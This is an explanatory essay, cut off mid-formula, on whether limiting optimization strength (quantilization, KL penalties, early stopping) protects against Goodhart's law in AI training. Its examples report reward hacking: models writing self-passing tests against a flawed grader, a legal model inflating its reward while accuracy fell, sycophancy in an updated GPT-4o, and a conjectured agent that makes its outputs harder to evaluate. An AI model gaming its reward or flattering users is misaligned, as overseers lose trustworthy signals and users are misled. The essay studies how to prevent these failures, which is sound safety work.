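# Whether Limiting Optimization Strength Escapes Goodhart's Law

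## What does it mean to limit how hard a proxy is optimized?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in a 1997 paper on audits in education: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Marks in an exam, for instance, normally track what a student knows, but someone under enough pressure to get high marks may start to cheat, which raises the marks without adding any knowledge.

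Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and select AI systems by score. The true objective, meaning what the designers want, is too complicated to write down in full, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of tests a program passes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a scoring model to those comparisons and then train the chatbot to score well on it. This scoring model, or reward model, is the proxy, and it never matches the true objective exactly.

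Designers can respond by improving the proxy. They can also accept its flaws and optimize it less hard, an approach called mild optimization.

### The Goodhart argument

The case for expecting trouble runs in four steps.

1. Designers choose a proxy because it goes together with the true objective in the situations they know.
2. Strong optimization leads out of those situations, since the very highest proxy scores tend to lie among outcomes that nobody has seen before.
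3. A correlation in familiar situations is no reason, by itself, to expect a correlation in unfamiliar ones.
4. Past some point, therefore, a higher proxy score stops bringing more of the true objective, which sinks back towards its average.

A commenter on the forum essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* made roughly this argument, with national income as the proxy and human flourishing as the true objective.

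Selection adds to the problem even when the proxy's errors are pure noise. *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, includes a case with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. No estimate is biased, but an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten, because one large overestimate among the five is enough. A more powerful system searches more options, so the error in the estimate it selects is likely to be larger.

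The fourth step is a substantive claim that is easy to confuse with a trivial one, that maximizing a proxy almost always yields less of the true objective than maximizing the true objective would. The trivial claim does not imply that the true objective ever declines. *The reverse Goodhart problem* gives a counterexample. If U is the proxy and V is a true objective that eventually falls as U rises, then someone whose true objective was 2U − V would see it rise faster and faster. Commenters replied that nobody finds such a lucky pair by choosing a proxy for its correlation with the true objective in familiar cases. That seems right as a default expectation, though not as a law.

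It is still unsettled exactly when optimizing a proxy harder lowers the true objective. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the main factor is how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful.

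Under unlimited optimization, a very small error in the proxy can lead to the worst outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction that has four switch settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a train crash. The proxy agrees on the first three but gives the crash 1.0, so any optimizer that keeps gaining power ends at the crash. More generally, Cross and colleagues proved that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can drive true value to its minimum. The theorem applies in the limit of infinite optimizing power, and they take it as a reason to build systems that stay well short of that limit.

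### The overoptimization curve

As a proxy is optimized harder, true value often rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimized a language model against them. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, flattened and then fell. Overoptimization is the stretch after the peak, where the proxy score still improves but the true objective gets worse.

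One of their methods was best-of-n: draw n answers from the model and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method the gold reward fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the distance that the outputs have moved from the starting model's, α reflects the early gains and β the later damage. The peak comes at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructed an example small enough to compute exactly. A system can produce five outputs. Half the time it produces a worthless one, and 16% of the time it produces a good one, worth 0.9. The proxy rates these two about correctly. Its highest scores, however, go to a pair of poor outputs that the system rarely produces, one worth 0.4 (3.5% of the time) and one worth 0.1 (0.5% of the time). Best-of-n then gives these averages:

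| Outputs drawn | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The system returns the good output more than half the time with eight draws, but with a hundred it almost always returns one of the two overrated outputs. The user would then have done slightly better with no selection.

The curve does not always take this shape. When Wahi moved the proxy's error onto the most common output, true value fell from the start. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested many small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards and found a drop in true reward in only 19.3% of experiments. They call the phenomenon common, "albeit not universal".

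A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) is a recent case in which accuracy fell without first visibly rising. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, its accuracy on a held-out pool of 320 examples had dropped by 43 percentage points, and its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and more legal phrasing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in direct preference optimization, a newer method that learns from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model.

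### Capping the strength

If the harm lies at the far end of the curve, a designer can try to keep the system from getting there. In the standard example of mild optimization, someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink, and the system paints the car and stops. A system built to maximize the number of pink cars would, in principle, convert every galaxy within reach into pink cars.

Mildness concerns how hard a system pushes toward its goal, so a more modest goal does not produce mildness by itself. Suppose the system gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Additional pink cars add no utility, but a maximizer will still prefer a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and it will use whatever resources it needs to raise that chance further.

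Designers can put the cap in several places:

- Quantilization limits the fraction kept: the agent ranks a trusted set of actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q.
- A KL penalty restrains distance, by charging the system during training for moving away from its starting behaviour.
- Early stopping limits the number of training steps.
- Bounded search limits how many samples a system draws, or how many moves ahead it plans.
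- Satisficing limits the level aimed for, so that the agent accepts any action whose result clears a set threshold.

### Measuring distance from a base distribution

Quantilization and KL penalties both require a base distribution, a spread of actions or outputs that the designers are prepared to trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, introduced quantilizers in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, which makes the resulting agent a compromise between a human and a maximizer. For a language model, the base distribution is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

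The intuition for trusting ordinary behaviour, from *When to use quantilization*, is that teachers may forget to penalize some possible failures but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. The proxy's unknown errors should then mostly concern behaviour that the base distribution rarely produces.

Two quantities describe how far an optimized policy has moved. (A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action.) The density ratio of an action is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. A ratio of 10 means that optimization has made the action ten times as likely. The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the natural logarithm of that ratio over the actions the optimized policy takes:

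KL = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/γ(a)],

where π is the optimized policy, γ is the base distribution, and the unit is the nat. The distance d in Gao and colleagues' formula is the square root of this number.

When a policy keeps only the top fraction q of a distribution, every discarded action has probability zero, and every kept action becomes 1/q times as likely as before so that the probabilities still add up to one. The density ratio is therefore 1/q for every action the policy can take, and the average of its logarithm is ln(1/q). This average is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the top half, 2.3 nats for the top tenth, and 4.6 nats for the top hundredth. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 nats for eight draws and 10 nats for 60,000.

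An older measure gives the same figure in different units. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines the strength of an optimization process as the improbability of doing at least as well by chance, measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability. Landing in the top half takes one bit, or 0.69 nats. Achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes two bits, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* works out. One commenter there objected that choosing the default distribution is the entire problem, because the same feat looks hard or easy depending on what one assumes would have happened anyway. The objection also applies to any limit that measures distance from a base distribution.

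KL divergence also doesn't measure how much damage optimization does. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and they warn against using it to compare methods. A small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal. In the legal-reasoning run, accuracy had fallen by a third when the logged KL divergence, an approximate measure, was still only about 0.007.

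Suppose the base distribution contains one catastrophic action that has the highest proxy score and a probability of one in a million. For a share-trading system, it might be the strategy that earns the most money but crashes the market in the process. A maximizer takes this action every time. A system that samples from the base distribution takes it once in a million choices, but gets no benefit from the proxy. A quantilizer that keeps the top half takes it twice in a million. A limit on KL divergence restricts only an average, so it leaves more room than the quantilizer does for one rare action to become likely.

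### What escaping would require

A system can easily avoid disaster by doing nothing new. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a company that runs an energy grid with human staff and acquires a highly capable coding agent. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps what it had. If the agent acts at random, a few small things may go wrong, but causing serious harm takes competence. To be worth building, a limited optimizer has to do better than the company did before it had the agent.

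Avoiding disaster is also easy for designers who know exactly where the proxy fails, since they can correct it and optimize as hard as they like. The Goodhart argument matters because designers don't know this. To escape it, a limit on optimization must therefore give better true results than the base distribution without causing catastrophe, and designers must be able to set the limit without knowing the proxy's errors.

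The last condition is the hardest to meet. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but the right amount can be hard to find. In Wahi's example, the best number of draws is eight, but the proxy scores keep rising smoothly up to 4,096 draws, so the best number can't be identified from those scores alone. As Wahi points out, true performance may begin to deteriorate before the proxy stops improving, so a sound stopping rule needs separate evidence about the quality of the work. Designers with plenty of such evidence have less need of the proxy, while those with little must choose the limit on some other basis, such as a bound on how much worse the results could be than those of the base distribution.

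Designers also have to define the limit, and they can define it badly. *Goodhart's Curse* lists mild optimization as a direct approach to the problem, but warns that a strong optimizer may find a loophole in the definition of "mild" that allows a lot of optimization.

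## Which kinds of proxy failure can a limit prevent?

Weaker optimization prevents only some kinds of proxy failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The types often occur together, but a limit on optimization strength affects each differently.

### Regressional: noise in the proxy

Regressional failure happens because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidates will usually be worse than their height suggests.

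In a simple model, true values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise with the same distribution. Gao and colleagues give the general formula: the share of a high score that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the total variance. Here that share is one half. Selecting the options with the highest proxy scores gives these averages:

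| Share kept | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 |

Stronger selection widens the gap between score and true value from 1.24 at the top 10% to 2.38 at the top 0.1%, but it also nearly doubles the true value. A designer who stopped at the top 10% for safety would lose 1.14 points of true value without preventing any harm. Halving every score corrects the designer's expectations without changing which option ranks first.

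*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) makes the stronger claim that optimizing a measure, "however weakly", raises the chance of missing the target. In this model, that is true only if hitting the target means getting as much true value as the proxy score indicated. Even weak selection increases true value, and stronger selection increases it more.

The result depends on every option having the same amount of noise. In the ten-action example from *Goodhart's Curse*, the bad actions have much noisier estimates than the good ones. Always taking the highest estimate yields about −17 on average, while choosing at random yields −5, so a limit would help. But an agent that knew which estimates were noisy could discount them heavily and would then nearly always pick an action worth 10.

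The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone optimized it and is no worse a guide at the top of its range. That seems right when the noise is equal across the range, in which case there is little reason to limit optimization.

Gao and colleagues also concluded from the formula that well-behaved noise was not the only flaw in their reward models. If it had been, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy score, but it fell. One candidate for the other flaw is noise with long tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that such noise can make optimization counterproductive. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal failure.

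### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal failure is the kind the Goodhart argument predicts. Strong optimization leads to unfamiliar situations, where the proxy stops tracking the true objective. For example, height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The designers may have fitted a model that is too simple, with errors that are small in the range they observed but large elsewhere. For instance, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length when more of it no longer helps. Or the world may work differently outside the observed range. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

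A small change to the normal model makes true value rise and then fall as the proxy score increases. Suppose the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.5, but only options with proxy² + true value² ≤ 25 are possible. At ordinary scores, each extra point on the proxy adds half a point of true value on average. Average true value peaks at about 1.8, where the proxy score is about 4, and then drops to 0 at the maximum score of 5, where no other true value is possible. Fewer than one option in 30,000 scores above 4, so a designer who picked the highest-scoring of a few hundred options would benefit from selection and almost certainly never see the decline.

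Mild optimization is best suited to preventing extremal failure. A limit prevents this failure if it keeps behaviour inside the range where people have checked the proxy, but it also rules out any real improvements outside that range. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to account for most of the β term in their formula, the part that eventually lowers the gold reward. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness. They infer the link to extremal failure from the shape of the curves and didn't test it separately.

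It is hard to know where to set the limit. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failure can involve a sharp change in behaviour with little or no warning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but a designer can't calculate how large the margin should be without knowing where the breaking point is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the extremal argument itself needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation between proxy and goal breaks down.

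### Causal: moving the measure directly

In causal failure, the proxy and the true objective are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the objective. The simplest version is direct manipulation, such as when a teacher raises students' recorded grades although they have learned nothing more. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from programming. Unit tests usually accompany correct code because careful development produces both, but a coding agent told to add tests can write some that pass without developing the code carefully.

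A limit helps with causal failures that build up gradually. A few windmills barely affect the wind, but many in one area can slow it enough to invalidate the model their builders relied on.

Shortcuts are harder to limit because they can be very close to ordinary behaviour. An empty test looks much like a real one and takes less effort to write. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's stated reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

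A larger case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of agreeable answers as well as good ones. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem. It published no measure of how much the update had changed the model, but it had expected a "fairly subtle update". Agreeable answers are common in any chatbot's output, so the model could become more agreeable without learning any unusual behaviour.

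*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives a formula that shows why a KL penalty can fail to prevent such shortcuts. If two outputs are equally likely under the base distribution, their relative probability after optimal training depends only on their proxy scores. If one scores higher by twice the penalty's coefficient, it becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, whether it is a real improvement or an exploit.

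A limit can work well against a shortcut that the base distribution rarely contains. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a small language model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any test function that the model defined for itself, as long as it ran without an error. Before training, the model never exploited this flaw. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 49.8% of its responses combined a wrong solution with a test it had written that passed. With a KL penalty, none did. The penalty also removed most of the benefit of training. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 40.7% with the penalty, compared with 45.4% without it.

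### Adversarial: pressure from another agent

Adversarial failure requires a second agent with its own goals. In colonial Hanoi, the government paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Manheim and Garrabrant model a subtler version, in which a regulator's measure equals its goal plus an error. Another agent knows the measure in advance and arranges the options so that large errors coincide with outcomes it wants. When the regulator selects high scores, it also selects large errors, and so picks what the other agent wanted. This works even if the regulator selects only weakly.

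Capping one's own optimization gives limited protection against an adversary. Suppose an adversary has planted 10% of the options in the base distribution and given them the highest proxy scores. A system that picks at random from all the options takes a planted one 10% of the time. Picking at random from the top half raises that to 20%, and picking from the top tenth raises it to 100%. The cap therefore helps as long as the adversary doesn't adapt. If the adversary raises its share to 50%, the system that picks from the top half takes only planted options. The cap still makes the attack harder, because corrupting half of the ordinary cases takes more work than corrupting a few extreme ones. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that agents may deliberately exploit failures caused by other agents' overoptimization, and avoiding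 overoptimization would remove those opportunities.

The system being trained can also be the adversary. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable agent could do this by putting some of its effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. The proxy would then become less accurate during optimization, so a limit based on earlier measurements would be too loose.

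### When distance limits the error

Limiting distance from a base distribution helps only if the proxy stays accurate nearby. Wahi formalizes this condition using a policy's proxy gap, which is its average proxy score minus its average true value. If every policy at KL divergence d from the base has a gap of at most ε(d), and ε is non-decreasing, then any policy within KL divergence D has a gap of at most ε(D).

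The proof is immediate, but testing the proxy on sample outputs isn't enough to establish ε for a real evaluator. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. The designer would need to know that the error is small for every policy within the limit.

Wahi also gives a bound that doesn't require knowing how error grows with distance. If the error on any single output lies within a range of width M, then moving a distance d from the base distribution changes the gap by at most

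M√(d/2).

When proxy scores and true values both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. To guarantee that the gap grows by at most 0.1, the KL divergence must then be at most 0.005 nats. A quantilizer at that limit discards only the lowest-scoring 0.5% of outputs, which leaves almost no room for improvement. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1, which is no help because the gap can never exceed 1.

A policy can also be closer to the base distribution and have a larger proxy gap. In Wahi's counterexample, the base distribution makes three outputs equally likely. All are worth 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One policy produces the first output 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. It is 0.280 nats from the base distribution, and its proxy gap is 0.15. Another policy raises the second output's probability to 40% and lowers the third's by the same amount.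 It is 0.013 nats away, but its gap is 0.40 because it shifts probability to the output that the proxy overrates.

Every output in that example is worth 0, so no true value is lost. But true value can also be lost close to the base distribution. In the version of Wahi's five-output system where the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, a policy only 0.44 nats from the base distribution has a true value of 0.04, down from 0.31. A quantilizer that keeps the top half would return the worthless output every time.

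| Type of failure | Does a limit help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Usually not | With equal, well-behaved noise, stronger selection still raises true value |
| Extremal | Yes, if it keeps behaviour within the range where people checked the proxy | The failure lies outside that range |
| Causal | Sometimes | It can block rare shortcuts and gradual damage, but common shortcuts take little optimization to reach |
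| Adversarial | A little | The other agent can adapt to the limit |

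## What does quantilization guarantee?

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become than it was under the base distribution. This guarantees a limit on the risk of harms, even ones nobody has thought of, provided that the base distribution rarely causes them.

### The procedure and the bound

Taylor's q-quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution γ.
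2. It ranks the actions by expected proxy score.
3. It works down from the top until the actions it has kept have a total base probability of q. If the last action would overshoot q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
4. It picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

Suppose four actions, ranked from highest proxy score to lowest, have base probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps all of the first action's 5 percentage points and 5 of the second action's 15, so it takes each of them half the time. The first action is then ten times as likely as before, and the second 3.3 times as likely.

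No action can become more than 1/q times as likely, because step 3 never keeps more than an action's full base probability and step 4 multiplies what it kept by 1/q. If π(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with c(a) ≥ 0. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

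A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so at most 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The proof assumes only that the harm c is never negative, so the designers don't need to know what the harms are.

In the share-trading example, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of choosing the one-in-a-million strategy that crashes the market. That may not be low enough, since an agent that made ten thousand such choices could be expected to crash the market once. The bound's usefulness also depends on how safe the base distribution is, and finding a safe one is a separate problem.

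The same inequality also limits how often a quantilizer can succeed. If humans manage a task once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behaviour manages it at most once in ten thousand. Quantilization works best on tasks that people already do fairly well. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick succeed in making coffee half the time. A quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of their attempts could succeed every time, if the proxy ranks successes above failures. If the base distribution were random motor commands instead, nearly every action would make the robot twitch. The designers would need a tiny q for the robot to make coffee, and the bound on harm would then be too loose to help.

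### Why no other policy does better

The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost function.

Any policy that satisfies the bound for every cost function must take each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q. This follows from applying the bound to a cost function that is 1 for action a and 0 for all others. The policy's expected cost is then the probability that it takes action a, which the bound limits to γ(a)/q.

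Second, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible when every action has a maximum probability. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its maximum allows, then does the same for the second-highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

### Setting q when the errors are unknown

Taylor also gave a second reading of quantilization, which connects it more directly to Goodhart's law. Suppose the designers know that the proxy overestimates true value by at most k on average over the base distribution, but not which actions it overestimates. To be safe, they imagine an adversary who decides where the errors go. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole error on the action whose probability has risen most. If that action is 1/q times as likely as before, the expected overestimate is k/q, so

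expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

For any maximum ratio, a quantilizer gets the highest proxy score, so some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If even that guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

This reading explains why a quantilizer picks at random. An agent that always takes an action whose base probability is one in a million makes that action a million times as likely. With k = 0.01, the proxy could overestimate that action by 10,000. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that some compromises between imitation and optimization have the same weakness. An algorithm that scores each action on a mixture of proxy reward and similarity to human behaviour, then takes the single best one, can have unlimited losses when the possible actions form a continuum.

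The formula also shows how to choose q. Suppose proxy scores in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.01:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score | Largest expected overestimate (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best choice here is to keep about the top 14%. Keeping only the top 2% guarantees no more than copying the base distribution does, and keeping the top 1% guarantees nothing.

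Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where an agent moves among states and a few of them report false rewards. They proved that two corrupt states can be enough to leave an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in the worst state permanently. The same can happen to an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to account for it. Choosing at random among the high-reward states avoids this, because the agent then spends only a small share of its time in the few corrupt states. For example, if 100 states report evenly spaced rewards up to 1 and one of the reports is false, an agent that picks randomly among the top 14 still averages a true reward of at least 0.86.

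Designers can therefore set quantilization's limit on optimization without knowing where the proxy's errors are, but they still need an upper bound on the average error. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, establishing that bound by testing takes many samples. Designers would have to see about three million samples without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that its probability is below one in a million.

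Quantilization can fail if q is too large or too small. In Wahi's original five-output example, keeping the top half raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.62 but still includes many mediocre outputs. Keeping the top 20% gives 0.79, which is better than the best result for best-of-n. Keeping the top 4% leaves only the two rare outputs that the proxy overrates, and the average true value drops to 0.36. If every action with a high proxy score is harmful, no q will work, and the designers need a different proxy.

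One alternative is to keep every action that scores within some percentage of the maximum, however rare those actions are. This includes fewer mediocre actions, but it is more likely to leave only harmful ones, and the 1/q bound no longer holds.

### Why not cut off the very top?

It seems odd for a quantilizer to keep the highest proxy scores if they are the most suspicious. Alex Altair raised this point in 2023 in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* and suggested sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead.

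Under the worst-case assumption, cutting the top 1% of actions loosens the bound on harm. The agent spreads its choices over 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so each remaining action is 11.1 times as likely as in the base distribution, rather than 10 times. The cut also lowers the average proxy score. It has no offsetting benefit, since an adversary can put the errors between the 90th and 99th percentiles as easily as at the top.

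In practice, designers may have reason to think that the errors are concentrated at the top. Cutting off the top 1% would remove the market-crashing strategy, which has the highest score. According to one reply to Altair, the cut is acceptable for simple tasks such as stacking blocks, if most of the danger comes from freak actions at the 99.99th percentile. According to another reply, designers who knew the exact distributions of true value and error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile, but the answer can be very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

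Designers would need a curve showing the average true value at each percentile of the proxy score. A quantilizer's average true value is the curve's average height over the top fraction q, so cutting off the top 1% helps exactly when the curve's average height there is lower than over the rest of that fraction. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this curve to analyse best-of-n and estimates it for problems whose answers can be verified as right or wrong. Without such a check on true value, designers can't tell whether the curve turns down at the top, and the worst-case argument for keeping the top still applies.

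### Hidden benefits can hide harms

The bound requires that costs are never negative, but ordinary actions can do good that the proxy misses. Such benefits count as negative costs and can cancel out harms in the average. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But a quantilizer that keeps the top half by proxy score might keep only the harmful actions and lose 100 every time.

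A guarantee survives if hidden benefits have a known maximum, B. Measured from that maximum, every action has a cost of zero or more, so the original proof applies. Carey shows that if the average hidden loss in the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

k/q + B(1 − q)/q.

In the example, k is 0, B is 100 and q is 0.5, which gives 100, exactly the loss that the quantilizer can suffer. Carey also worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions:

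| What the designers can assume | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Hidden benefits have a limit, hidden harms may not | Quantilization |
| Hidden harms have a limit, hidden benefits may not | Imitation or full optimization, depending on the numbers |
| Neither has a limit | Imitation |

When hidden harms have a limit, full optimization can lose at most that amount, so there is less reason to limit optimization. When neither hidden harms nor hidden benefits have a limit, any departure from the base distribution could mean doing slightly more of something terrible or slightly less of something wonderful.

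The first row is a reasonable model for a narrow task, such as painting a car, where things can go much worse than expected but not much better. It fits less well when actions have large long-term consequences. Small everyday choices may have very good or very bad effects many years later, and these effects may roughly cancel out across everything people do. According to MIRI, one weakness of quantilizers is that they behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

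### What counts as one action

*Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on LessWrong, argues that they are safe because they choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. The number of each depends on how the designers divide up the possibilities.

Suppose the designers list 100 plans, one of them dangerous, and make each equally likely. A quantilizer that keeps the top half by proxy score takes the dangerous plan at most 2% of the time. Now suppose they replace the dangerous plan with 99 trivially different versions of it and keep the other 99 plans, again making each equally likely. The dangerous versions now make up half the list. If they also have the highest proxy scores, the quantilizer will take one of them every time.

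The bound still holds in the second case, but the base distribution is much more dangerous. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour avoids this particular problem. If people follow the dangerous plan once in a million times, then after it is split into 99 versions, the combined probability of those versions is still one in a million.

The choice of base distribution also matters for an argument that quantilizers are useless. A post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer limited to about log₂(1/q) bits of output. The post considers quantilization a failure on the grounds that researchers had already found restrictions on an AI's output inadequate.

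Suppose that any strategy a computer program can describe in n bits has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ then keeps only strategies that score at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer can use its bits to pick from a numbered list of random samples from the base distribution. A list a few times 2ⁿ long very probably includes a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ of that distribution, so the optimizer needs only a few more than n bits to match the quantilizer.

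This shows that the two get similar proxy scores with that particular base distribution, but not that they are equally dangerous. A short program might describe a catastrophic strategy that a human would almost never follow. An optimizer that can output any short program could choose it despite the limit on its output, while a quantilizer based on human behaviour almost never would. The optimizer becomes much safer if it can use its bits only to choose among fresh samples of human behaviour, because those samples would rarely include such a strategy. Two bits let it choose among four samples, so no action can become more than four times as likely as it is in human behaviour, the same limit as for a 0.25-quantilizer.

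### Many decisions in a row

Most useful tasks take more than one decision. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as it would be for a human, so a complete sequence can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. For q = 0.1 and ten steps, that factor is 10¹⁰, so a sequence that a human would follow once in ten billion times could become certain. If the agent instead ranks complete ten-step plans and quantilizes once, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely.

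Quantilizing complete plans is safer than quantilizing each step, but it accomplishes much less. Suppose a task has ten steps and a human gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The human completes the task once in 1,024 attempts on average. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete plans can succeed at most ten times as often, or about 1% of the time. An agent that keeps the better half of the options at each step could succeed every time, but its bound on harm is 1,024 times the base level. A reply to Altair makes a similar point about ambitious tasks such as curing cancer. A plan made of a hundred consecutive 99th-percentile actions is far more extreme than a 99th-percentile plan, and it quickly leads to unfamiliar situations.

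The bound is much better if harm adds up from step to step, because each step's expected harm, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times the base level. But some harms come from combinations of steps that are harmless individually. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes each equally likely. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The agent could spell out the code of a hostile AI without making any single trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer that treated each trade separately would be very unlikely to do this by accident, but a bound that assumes harms add up can't rule it out.

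Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here each state carries its own unknown penalty, and total harm is a weighted sum of the penalties for the states the agent visits. The base distribution becomes a reference policy, such as a human's way of doing the task. Kosoy's "quantilal" policy maximizes

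average reward − η × (largest visit ratio).

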